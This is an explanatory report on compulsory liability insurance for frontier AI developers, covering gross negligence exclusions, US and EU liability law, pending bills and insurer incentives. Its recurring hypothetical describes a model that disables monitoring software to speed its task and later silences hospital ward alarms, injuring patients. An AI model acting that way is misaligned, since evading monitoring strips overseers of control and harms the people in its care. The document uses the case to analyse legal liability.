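# Compulsory Liability Insurance for Frontier AI and the Exclusion of Gross Negligence

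## What is compulsory liability insurance, and what counts as gross negligence?

Compulsory liability insurance is insurance that the law requires a person or company to hold before engaging in an activity, so that there is money to pay people the activity injures. Most people know it from driving. Several scholars and insurers now propose requiring it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The requirement could apply to the developer, which trains and releases a model, or to the deployer, which uses the model in its own business or builds it into a product.

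A compulsory insurance law has to settle what the insurance covers, and bad conduct is difficult to deal with. Liability insurers generally refuse to pay for harm that a policyholder causes on purpose. Some policies also exclude harm caused by gross negligence, which roughly means carelessness far beyond the ordinary. After a large AI accident, the victims' lawyers will look for a warning that the company ignored, and they may well find one, because developers test their models before release and keep the results. Whether the insurer pays could then depend on how a court defines gross negligence, and the definition varies between jurisdictions.

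### One claim, from accident to payment

In a hypothetical case, a developer runs a safety test on a model that can operate other software by itself. In 3 of 100 simulated runs, the model switches off monitoring software because the monitoring slows down its task. The developer releases the model anyway. A hospital group, the deployer, runs it on its network, and the model silences the alarms on a ward. Patients come to harm and sue the developer.

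The developer holds a liability policy, a contract under which an insurer pays the damages that the policyholder owes to others. The developer pays a yearly premium for this cover. It also bears the first $10 million of any loss, called the retention. Above the retention, the insurer will pay up to a limit of $200 million.

When a developer is sued, it forwards the lawsuit to its insurer. In the United States and Canada, most liability policies contain a duty to defend, which means the insurer hires and pays the lawyers if even one of the claims might be covered. The insurer must then defend the whole suit, including any groundless claims. Elsewhere, insurers more often reimburse reasonable legal costs and leave the policyholder to find its own lawyers. Insurers normally pay legal costs in addition to the policy limit, though some policies deduct them from it.

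The duty to pay damages is narrower because it depends on what the court finds, not on what the patients allege. Suppose the policy has an exclusion (a term that removes certain losses from cover) for gross negligence, and the patients allege both ordinary and gross negligence. The insurer cannot yet know which they will prove, so it will probably defend under a "reservation of rights", a letter that preserves its right to refuse payment later.

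Suppose the court awards $260 million and the developer has $60 million. If the exclusion does not apply, the developer pays the first $10 million, the insurer pays the next $200 million, and the developer pays the last $50 million with the rest of its money. If the court finds gross negligence and the exclusion applies, the insurer pays nothing and the patients share the developer's $60 million. Lawyers and economists call a company like this judgment-proof because it cannot pay the damages a court could award. The prospect of those damages therefore does not fully deter it.

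A claim can also fail because of timing. A model may be released in one year, injure someone the next, and lead to a lawsuit the year after that. An "occurrence" policy covers injuries that happen while the policy is in force, even if the claim comes later, whereas a "claims-made" policy covers claims made while it is in force. Insurers moved towards claims-made policies after they faced asbestos claims under policies they had sold decades earlier.

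### What changes when the law compels the purchase

A gross negligence exclusion is easier to defend in insurance of the policyholder's own property than in liability insurance. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Luftfahrzeug-Kaskoversicherung* (2011), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, concerned an ultralight aircraft that hit a tree, killing the pilot. He was managing director of the company that claimed on the policy for the lost aircraft. The insurer refused to pay, arguing that he had been grossly negligent. Either the insurer or the company would bear the loss, and both had agreed to the exclusion. In liability insurance, the same clause can leave the loss with someone who never agreed to it, such as a hospital patient.

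A company that buys liability insurance voluntarily does so to protect its own assets, not for that patient's sake. It chooses how much to buy and may accept a broad exclusion in return for a lower premium. Legislatures make insurance compulsory largely because they fear that companies will be unable to pay for the harm they cause, and a company that cannot pay also has less reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance is thus meant to protect the victim too, which makes its terms a public concern. Legislatures therefore tend to set a minimum limit and restrict exclusions. They may also let the victim claim from the insurer itself (direct action) and leave the insurer to seek repayment from the policyholder afterwards (recourse).

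Insurers still have a serious reason to want the exclusion. Policyholders have less incentive to prevent a loss that someone else will bear, a problem known as moral hazard. A developer has less to lose by ignoring a warning if it knows its insurer will pay for the resulting harm.

### The ladder of fault

Lawyers grade fault by how far conduct fell below the standard of care and by the wrongdoer's state of mind. The developer's fault could fall into any of these grades, depending on what it did with the warning from the safety test.

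- Ordinary negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The developer's engineers look into the three bad runs, decide too quickly that a quirk of the simulation caused them, and clear the release. A careful team would have run the test again.
- Gross negligence is carelessness far below that standard. The report lands in a shared folder, nobody has the job of reading it, and the release goes ahead on schedule.
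- Recklessness means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk. The executive in charge reads the report, understands that the model is likely to do the same on customers' networks, and ships it because a competitor is about to launch.
- Wilful misconduct is deliberate wrongdoing, though some courts stretch it to cover reckless indifference. The executive has the three runs struck from the report and tells the hospital that the model passed.
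- Intent, at the top, means wanting the harm. The developer releases the model in order to damage the hospital.

The highest degree of fault will be rare in AI accidents. Most disputes would arise over the middle degrees, which are close together and whose order is less settled than a list suggests. International shipping law settles part of that order. In the English Admiralty judgment *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG v Samskip Multimodal BV*, Baker (2026) quotes a 2021 International Maritime Organization resolution on when a shipowner loses the right to cap its liability. The resolution requires fault analogous to wilful misconduct, which it ranks above gross negligence.

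The same case raises a question that any claim against a company will face, which is whose state of mind counts. The container ship Solong ran into an anchored tanker in March 2025, and a jury later convicted her captain of gross negligence manslaughter. But the owners' right to cap their liability depended on their own conduct, not the captain's. Baker accepted that a court would still have to decide whose conduct in the corporate hierarchy counted as the owner's, and that knowingly employing a dangerous captain could be the owner's own fault. Similarly, in the hospital case, the knowledge of an engineer who saw the three bad runs may not count as the developer's. The developer's executives might never have heard of those runs, or might have known for years that the release team disregarded test results.

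### One phrase, several tests

California has the plainest definition. In *City of Santa Barbara v. The Superior Court of Santa Barbara County* (2007), a girl with epilepsy had drowned at a city summer camp after her mother signed away any claim for negligence. The Supreme Court of California held that such a release generally does not cover gross negligence, which it defined as either a lack of "even scant care" or "an extreme departure from the ordinary standard of conduct". Neither phrase requires that the defendant knew of the danger. California treats recklessness as a separate category, which applies when a person acts and "knows or should know it is highly probable that harm will result". The court acknowledged that some other jurisdictions treat gross negligence and recklessness as the same thing.

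New York is one of the places that come close to doing so, at least where a contract limits liability. In *Colnaghi, USA, Ltd. v. Jewelers Prot. Servs., Ltd* (1993), burglars had entered a Manhattan art gallery through a skylight that the alarm company had not wired, and had taken 20 paintings. The gallery's expert called the system "far below professional standards and customary practice in the industry", which sounds very much like California's extreme departure. The New York Court of Appeals ruled that this was not enough, because gross negligence "differs in kind, not only degree" from ordinary negligence and must show reckless disregard for others' rights or smack of intentional wrongdoing. The court added that leaving the skylight unwired might be gross negligence as other places use the term.

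The same court reached a different result in a second burglary case, *Abacus Fed. Sav. Bank v ADT Sec. Servs., Inc*. The bank alleged that two security companies had known for weeks, if not months, that their equipment was malfunctioning, and had neither investigated nor told the bank. Judge Ciparick (2012), writing for the court, held that this conduct, if true, was gross negligence. The court was ruling only on the allegations, which Ciparick warned might not be proved. Still, the alleged conduct closely resembles ignoring a failed safety test, and the New York cases suggest that a developer that skips a standard test is in a much better position than one that runs it, sees the failures and tells no one.

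New York courts also define gross negligence as a failure "to exercise even slight care", which is nearly California's wording.

The Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* defines gross negligence to decide when a court may award damages as punishment. The definition has an objective and a subjective part, and both must be met. The objective part requires that the conduct, seen from the actor's standpoint at the time, involved "an extreme degree of risk, considering the probability and magnitude of the potential harm". The subjective part requires that the actor had "actual, subjective awareness of the risk involved" and proceeded with "conscious indifference" to others. California's recklessness is easier to prove in this respect, because someone can be reckless by failing to see what they should have seen.

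The objective half matters for AI because people often worry about unlikely disasters. In *Medina v. Zuniga*, the Texas Supreme Court confirmed that the likelihood of harm bears on whether a risk was extreme, according to *Texas Supreme Court Confirms Probability of Harm as Necessary Element* (2019) by the law firm Hawkins Parnell & Young. In *Dennis Rayner and Joe Tex Xpress, Inc. v. Krista Dillon*, a Texas appeal court said that a remote possibility of injury is not an extreme risk. A one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe is therefore hard to call extreme, however terrible the catastrophe. But the likelihood depends on whether one counts a single run of a model or all of its runs. Three failures in 100 runs may look tolerable for a single run, but a widely used model may run millions of times, which makes some failure almost certain.

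German law also looks at both the conduct and the person. Under the Bundesgerichtshof's test, a person is grossly negligent if they breach the required care to an unusually high degree and disregard what, in translation, "should have been obvious to anyone" in the circumstances. The lapse must also be personally inexcusable. In the aircraft case, the appeal court inferred a serious breach from the collision with the tree. The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back, partly because the appeal court had made no findings on the pilot's personal fault. It also held in a workplace accident case that a grave breach of duty does not by itself prove grave personal fault. This subjective test differs from the Texan one, which requires awareness of the danger, because failing to notice a danger can also be inexcusable.

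English judges have long distrusted the idea of gross negligence as a separate category. One Victorian judge dismissed it as ordinary negligence with a "vituperative epithet". JD Supra's *Corporate Trustees* quotes the Court of Appeal's 2007 observation that English civil law had never recognised it as "a concept distinct from civil negligence". But commercial contracts often use the phrase, so judges have to give it a meaning. *When is negligence "gross" negligence (contractually speaking)?*, by the law firm CMS, describes a ruling that derived the meaning from the contract as a whole.

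The usual starting point for defining gross negligence is *Red Sea Tankers Ltd and Others v Papachristidis and Others* (1997), a dispute over advice to buy an oil tanker. Mr Justice Mance thought the term could cover both knowing risk-taking and "serious disregard of or indifference to an obvious risk", as quoted in Conyers' *The Boundaries and Benefits of Gross Negligence under Cayman Islands Law*. So someone can be grossly negligent without being aware of the risk. The bar remains high, though, and Conyers also quotes Mrs Justice Cockerill's view that even a serious lapse will probably fall short. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The slippery concept of gross negligence* reports that the High Court spoke of "jaw-dropping" negligence in Nigeria's failed claim against JP Morgan Chase over money transferred from the country's account.

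The table applies these tests to three versions of the hospital case. Its entries are inferences from the wording and cases above, and a court could disagree with any of them.

| | Developer never ran a standard test | Warning arrived, nobody read it | Executives understood the warning and shipped anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Possibly gross | Probably gross | Gross, and probably reckless |
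| New York (contract cases) | Probably not | Uncertain | Probably gross |
| Texas | Not without actual awareness of the risk | Not without actual awareness of the risk | Gross if the risk was extreme |
| Germany | Only if the need was obvious and the lapse inexcusable | Probably gross, if inexcusable | Gross |
| England (contract cases) | Unlikely | Possible, if the risk was obvious | Probably gross |

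Courts developed most of these tests for other purposes, such as deciding whether a signed release holds or whether a jury may punish, and they may not read an exclusion in an AI liability policy the same way. An insurer could reduce the doubt by writing its own definition into the policy, but the parties could still dispute the facts. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 425. "Gross Negligence" Explained*, a set of notes to a standard jury instruction, treats gross negligence as generally a question of fact, so it may be decided only at trial, years after the accident. Judges disagree about it too. In the skylight case, two lower courts thought there was enough evidence for a trial, but the highest court did not. In the bank case, the highest court found gross negligence properly alleged where the court below had seen only ordinary negligence.

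This uncertainty affects whether the injured patients get paid. If the developer's compulsory policy excludes gross negligence, proving that the developer had the warning and did nothing may release the insurer from paying. If the developer has enough money, it pays the patients itself. If it doesn't, they bear the loss unless the law requires the insurer to pay first, or a public fund or another company covers it.

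## What liability would the insurance have to pay for?

A liability insurer pays only what its policyholder legally owes. If the patients in the hospital case have no valid claim against the developer, the developer's $200 million policy will pay them nothing, however dangerous the model was. The effect of an insurance mandate therefore depends on liability law, and much of that law is unsettled for AI.

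Weil and Arnold (2025), two legal scholars, made this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, addressed to experts advising California on frontier AI. The experts' draft had suggested that encouraging insurance could make companies take account of the costs they impose on others. Weil and Arnold replied that a company that doesn't expect to be liable has no reason to buy cover. Forcing it to buy cover doesn't solve the problem either, because the insurance would no longer reflect the risk.

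Some invented numbers show why. Suppose each year there is a 1% chance of an accident like the one at the hospital, with damages large enough to use up the $200 million policy. If the developer always has to pay, the insurer needs $2 million a year just to cover expected claims. If victims win only one such case in ten, it needs $200,000. If a statute makes the developer immune, it needs little more than the cost of getting lawsuits dismissed. The model is equally dangerous in all three cases, but halving the danger cuts expected claims by $1 million in the first, $100,000 in the second and almost nothing in the third.

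Weil and Arnold list several ways liability could fall short. The law may have gaps, legislatures may create safe harbours (rules that protect a company from suit if it meets set conditions), federal law may displace state law, or existing rules may go unenforced. A legislature could avoid relying on the courts by ordering the insurer to pay on proof of injury alone, much as workers' compensation does. But that would be a new liability rule, and the legislature would still have to decide which injuries count as caused by AI.

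### Routes to liability in the United States

Victims of an AI accident would mostly rely on state law, and the most obvious claim is negligence. The patients would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused their injuries. The developer could contest each step. There is no established standard for how much testing a careful developer does. The developer will also blame the hospital for letting the model near its alarms. If a criminal had used the model to attack the ward, the developer would say that the crime was the real cause. American courts also generally refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by negligence, which would rule out many claims after, say, an AI-caused outage at a payments company.

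Product liability depends more on the product than on the conduct of the company that made it. A seller can owe damages for a defective design or an inadequate warning, and in some claims having been careful is no defence. But courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product, as noted by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology and is promoting a bill to settle the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot app go forward, but only where they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. Many states also expect the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. That is hard to show for an AI model, because its behaviour comes from training and nobody designed it line by line. The patients might point to a later version that leaves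 monitoring software alone, if there is one.

The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities is the route to liability that would help victims most. Under it, someone who blasts rock with dynamite is strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for the kind of harm that makes blasting dangerous. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, applies the doctrine to activities that are not in common use and that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. In the Noema article *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil argues for treating frontier AI development in the same way as blasting or keeping wild animals. The common-use requirement could be argued either way, because hundreds of millions of people use AI models but only a few companies build them. Courts have been slow to add new activities to the category,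 and an insurer could not be sure whether they would add this one.

The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects whether anyone finds out how careless the developer was. In a negligence case, the patients' lawyers will focus on the ignored warning. Under strict liability they could win without mentioning it, unless they also wanted punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter. If the warning didn't come up at trial, an insurer that wanted to rely on a gross negligence exclusion would itself usually have to prove gross negligence.

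### Bills that would widen liability

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would settle the dynamite question by declaring frontier AI development abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which the bill defines as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. They could not argue in their defense that the model acted on its own. The bill exempts independent deployers from this liability, though the hospital could still face an ordinary negligence claim.

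The deaths and injuries can come from separate events within any 12 months, involving any of one developer's models. The accident on the ward might therefore start as a negligence claim in January and fall under strict liability in November, when similar accidents elsewhere bring the total to 100 deaths. That would be difficult for an insurer, which has to estimate a claim's cost early. The bill also makes every frontier developer that contributed to a model liable for the whole loss and leaves them to divide it among themselves afterwards. A developer's insurer could therefore have to pay for harm that came partly from another company's modifications.

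The bill does not require insurance, and one of its clauses could interfere with it. To stop developers from pushing costs onto their customers, the clause voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a developer for liability under the Act. Liability insurers promise to indemnify and defend their policyholders, so the clause could also void their policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, describes the clause as protection for downstream companies, and a court would probably read it that way. A state that wanted to combine this bill with an insurance mandate should still add an exception for insurers.

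US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*, 2025), which would let victims bring product liability claims under federal law. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Leake & Andersson, lists claims for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. It also lists strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects, even if the developer used "all possible care". The Act would help patients who cannot see inside a model, because a court could sometimes infer a design defect from the kind of accident, without proof of exactly what was wrong.

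Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer that substantially modifies or deliberately misuses a system could be liable as if it were the developer. If the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the deployer may also have to pay in its place and then seek repayment. A right to repayment from an insolvent company is worth little, so the deployer's insurer might in effect be insuring the developer as well.

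In March 2026, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released a broader discussion draft that takes much the same approach. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for financial, reputational and psychological harm as well as physical harm. Cover for that range of harm would be much harder to price than cover for bodily injury.

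### Bills that would narrow it

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would instead limit developers' liability. As PPC Land (2026) describes it, a frontier developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before release would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. They must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

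The shield covers only very large accidents, which has an odd result. A developer that carelessly released a dangerous model could owe damages after an accident that injured 50 people but nothing after a similar one that injured 150. Victims of the larger accident could not always recover damages even if they proved gross negligence. If the test report lay unread in a shared folder, California's courts would probably find gross negligence, but the developer would not have consciously taken a risk it never learned of. The only claims left to the victims would very likely fall under a gross negligence exclusion.

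OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. An OpenAI representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, argued in testimony for avoiding inconsistent state rules. That is a fair argument for uniform safety requirements, but it doesn't justify freeing careless developers from liability for their worst accidents. Even the bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, wrote in April 2026, while it was still in committee, that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief.

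California's SB 813 proposed a different shield, under which developers could earn protection from tort claims by meeting the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. Accounts conflict on whether the bill became law. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, wrote in late July that it had failed that session, but there are also reports that the governor signed it in September. The legislature's record would settle this and is worth checking before relying on the shield or its absence. As Weil describes the bill, it offered immunity but did not require insurance. He also reports that Connecticut enacted a milder version in spring 2026, a pilot scheme under which certification helps a company in court without fully protecting it.

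### Audits, and the Democrats' October plans

The main frontier AI bill in the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would leave developers' liability mostly unchanged. Introduced by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, it would make the largest developers hire licensed "independent verification organizations" to assess their handling of catastrophic risk. Violations would carry civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. The government would collect those penalties, so they would not compensate the patients. The bill would not require developers to carry insurance, although Weil has proposed amending it so that insurers do the verifying.

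Verifiers would be almost immune from liability. A victim could sue one only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a public health statute that expressly requires more than recklessness. If a verifier recklessly approved a dangerous model, the victims would have to seek compensation for the whole loss from the developer and its insurer.

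The audits could also make gross negligence easier to prove. A verifier would have to report at least every six months, identify any serious weakness and recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to respond in writing. A developer that received such a report and did nothing would closely resemble the security companies in the New York bank case, which had allegedly known for weeks that their equipment was failing. The bill exempts the reports from public records requests, but that exemption would not by itself stop a court from ordering a developer to hand them over in a lawsuit.

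The FRONTIER Act would leave most state tort law in place. It preserves generally applicable law but would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. A state requirement only to hold insurance seems to fall outside those areas. If the state also required the insurer to inspect the developer's models, the developer could argue that this amounted to outside auditing. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the bill's referral to House committees on 23 July 2026 as its latest action.

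Democrats in both chambers put forward plans on 7 October 2026. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have a federal agency write safety standards and would require independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* adds that she wants legal accountability for foreseeable harms. "Foreseeable" suggests a standard closer to negligence than to strict liability, but the framework is not a bill, and the word could still be defined in several ways. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat circulated draft legislation to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers.

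| Proposal | When the developer would owe damages | Insurance duty | Last known status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Catastrophic harm, without proof of fault | None | Model text, July 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Defective design, poor warnings, broken warranties; strict for unreasonably dangerous defects | None in Leake & Andersson's summary | Referred to a Senate committee, September 2025 |
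| Illinois SB 3444 | For critical harms, only if intentional or reckless (or if it had not published the required documents) | None in PPC Land's account | In committee, April 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | No new rule; existing state law continues | None | In House committees |
| Cantwell framework | Foreseeable harms, standard not specified | None reported | Framework, October 2026 |
| House Democrat's draft | Easier to sue, standard not reported | None reported | Draft, October 2026 |

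### The Trump administration's reliance on existing law

The Trump administration has argued that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, both think existing liability laws would work better than new regulation. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". It did not say what would happen to a company that didn't comply.

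This approach relies heavily on law that, as Eastland's legal experts note, has few precedents on who pays for the acts of an AI agent or how careful its developer must be. It also has an internal tension, because most of this liability law is state law and the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to displace state AI laws. Congress could reconcile the two aims by keeping general tort law and displacing only AI-specific statutes, but that would also rule out state laws that would resolve the open liability questions, such as the Future of Life Institute's bill.

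Congress may not make much progress without the president's support. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described Senate talks on a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Trump said the same week that existing powers were adequate. Even a strong duty of care would not ensure that developers could pay what they owe. The judgment-proof developer would still have only $60 million to pay a $260 million judgment.

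### The European Union

The European Parliament proposed compulsory AI insurance years before these American debates. Its resolution of 20 October 2020 asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a regulation on AI liability, and attached a full draft. The draft would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them to carry liability insurance. "Operators" included the business running a system and, in some cases, the company providing continuing technical support for it.

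Parliament's non-binding resolution made the scheme insurable by capping liability at low amounts. An operator would have owed at most €2 million for death and injury, and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. People harmed by the same operation of a system would have had to share those amounts. The patients in the hospital case, who were awarded $260 million, would have received about a hundredth of that.

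The Commission proposed a weaker plan in September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which kept liability based on fault but made fault easier for victims to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The proposal left strict liability and compulsory insurance for a later review. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement and would withdraw the proposal. It did so later that year, so the review will not take place.

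That leaves the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which member states must apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, a question American courts have not settled. Anyone injured by a defective AI system can claim from its manufacturer without proving fault. A court can presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows it is likely. The directive sets no cap on damages.

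It still leaves gaps, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. A company that lost money when an AI agent shut down its systems would need another legal basis for its claim. Manufacturers may also escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict that defence. A developer that had seen three bad runs in its own tests could hardly use this defence.

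### Does any jurisdiction require AI liability insurance?

No known law in force in the United States or the European Union requires companies to carry liability insurance because they develop frontier AI. The EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't require manufacturers to carry it. California's main frontier AI statute, SB 53 of 2025, is about reporting risks and safeguards, and *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that it doesn't focus on assigning liability for harm. Weil's July 2026 article also treats an insurance mandate as not yet enacted. It is harder to rule out a requirement in every other country or in the rules for a particular industry.

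Some older mandates do apply to AI because of what it is used for. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the motor insurer pay first when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. Neither rule would help a hospital patient, because both apply only to vehicles.

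## Would compulsory insurance make frontier AI developers more careful?

Supporters of compulsory insurance think it would make developers that couldn't pay full damages more careful, because an insurer has its own money at stake and can charge careless developers more. Critics reply that insurance gives companies that could have paid damages themselves less reason to be careful, and that insurers are often bad at telling careful customers from careless ones.

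### Why a company that cannot pay takes too little care

In the hospital case, the court awarded $260 million against a developer with $60 million. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such an accident each year, and better testing would halve that chance. The testing would prevent $1.3 million of harm in an average year (0.5% of $260 million). But an uninsured developer can lose only its $60 million, so the testing saves it only $300,000 a year. If the testing costs $1 million, it is worth doing, but the developer has no financial reason to do it.

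Suppose the law makes the developer buy the $200 million policy. If the accident happens, the developer still loses its $60 million, but the insurer also loses $200 million, so the testing saves the insurer $1 million a year on average. If the insurer notices the testing and cuts the premium by that amount, the developer saves $1.3 million in total, which covers the cost of the testing.

The table compares this developer with one that has $100 billion. It shows what each would save per year by doing the testing.

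| | No insurance | Insured, premium ignores testing | Insured, premium reflects testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer with $60 million | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | $1.3 million |
| Developer with $100 billion | $1.3 million | $0.3 million | $1.3 million |

For an accident this large, insurance makes the poorer developer more careful if the insurer monitors it, and otherwise changes nothing. For a smaller accident, insurance can make that developer less careful. A $60 million award would cost it the full amount without insurance but only its $10 million retention with insurance. The richer developer already had enough reason to do the testing, so insurance can only weaken its incentive or leave it unchanged. The two developers illustrate the two sides of the debate, and a mandate would affect both kinds of company.

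*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the research behind this reasoning and applies it to frontier AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that offers AI insurance, so he has an interest in the answer. He says the company did not fund the research, which two AI governance organisations supported.

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance against damages it could never pay, so economists often recommend making insurance compulsory. But T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that precautions can be cheap for a company close to bankruptcy, because the money it spends on them would otherwise go to victims after an accident. This effect shrinks as accidents become less likely, so it gives little reason to expect such a company to guard against rare AI disasters. Economists also disagree about whether to require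 insurance or a minimum level of assets. In some models, an asset requirement works better when the company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance works better when it mainly controls how bad the accident is.

In other industries, companies take less care when bankruptcy limits their losses. Trout cites two studies of environmental harm as strong evidence of this, and one of them, by Judson Boomhower, as evidence that compulsory insurance can help. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther reached a similar conclusion about underground fuel tanks in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011). They argued that insurance could lead firms to take the right amount of care even though fines and rules had not. Small firms could escape fines through bankruptcy, and firms ignored rules on how to manage the risk.

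### What insurers can do besides pay

An insurer can charge a careless developer more, make it bear part of each loss, inspect its models, or refuse to cover it until it fixes a problem. Refusal would be especially powerful under a mandate, because a developer that no insurer would cover could not lawfully operate. Insurers sometimes also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. American car insurers funded crash tests long before the federal safety agency ran its own, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags.

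Weil contrasts insurers with auditors whom developers choose and pay. An auditor that approves a dangerous model may lose its reputation, while an insurer that does so also loses capital. This advantage is real but limited. An underwriter, the employee who decides which risks to accept, may sell cheap policies this year and leave the claims to a successor. The insurer also risks its capital only up to the policy limit. With a limit of $200 million, it loses no more from a $50 billion disaster than from the one at the hospital, so it has no financial reason to worry more about the larger one.

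Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are the best-known sceptics of the idea that insurers can act as regulators. According to Trout's summary, *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) gives examples of insurers that failed to control moral hazard, underpriced risks to win customers, or helped policyholders avoid liability by ticking boxes. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but they object to counting a retention as one of the insurer's safety tools, because a retention is the part of the loss that nobody has insured.

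They are right, and this matters in the hospital case. The developer's $10 million retention gives it a reason to be careful, but it would have had that reason without the policy. Trout replies that even a small retention can change behaviour a great deal, but the experiment he cites concerned health insurance, which is quite different from a company deciding whether to release a model.

### When insurers do more good than harm

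Trout combines the two arguments in a simple model. He draws it as a diagram, but it can also be written as an equation:

care with insurance = *C* − *D* − *M* + *R*

*C* is the ideal level of care, at which spending another dollar on precautions would prevent exactly a dollar of harm. *D* is how far the company fell short of that level before it had insurance, for instance because it couldn't pay for a large accident. *M* is the care it stops taking because of moral hazard, and *R* is the care the insurer's efforts add. Insurance makes the company more careful if *R* is larger than *M*.

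If *D* is zero, the company was already taking the right amount of care and the insurer has nothing to correct. A large *D* leaves more room for improvement, but the insurer still has to bring that improvement about. A higher policy limit tends to increase *M*, because the company passes more of its losses to the insurer. Trout does not estimate any of these quantities, so we can use the model to see what the two sides disagree about, but not to determine who is right.

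He then argues that insurers usually make more effort with a few large companies than with millions of consumers, because an inspection costs little compared with a large premium. They also make more effort when losses are large and rare, because they have to investigate in advance instead of learning from thousands of small claims. Insurers cope fairly well with a known danger whose probability is uncertain, but badly with dangers that nobody has thought of.

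Trout finds that specialised insurers, especially mutuals, control moral hazard better than other insurers. Competition can push insurers to try harder, but it can also discourage them from paying for research that would help their rivals. He therefore favours a narrow mandate that would lead the main developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions, since there are few developers and the possible losses are huge, but it does not meet the condition that the law be clear. When liability depends on proving negligence, an insurer can reduce its losses by making the model safer or by making negligence harder to prove, and it will tend to choose whichever is cheaper. Strict liability makes the second strategy less useful.

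### Is frontier AI the kind of industry insurers could improve?

Trout first asks whether developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise money from investors just after causing a disaster, and smaller start-ups probably could not pay. He concludes that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages, is not the industry's main problem, which surprised him because he had argued the opposite in earlier work.

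The largest start-ups have grown since he wrote. He put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, and Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that the figure had passed $65 billion. Revenue doesn't show how much cash a company holds, but growth on that scale strengthens his conclusion. It also weakens the simplest argument for a mandate, since more of the leading developers now resemble the case in the second row of the table.

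Trout thinks other distortions are more important. Developers are racing for market share, and work on preventing a rare disaster attracts few customers. Safety research is expensive, and competitors can use much of it for free. One company's accident could turn the public against the whole industry, so each company has a reason to leave spending on safety to the others. Founders tend to be optimists, and the one most willing to rush ahead probably underestimates the danger most.

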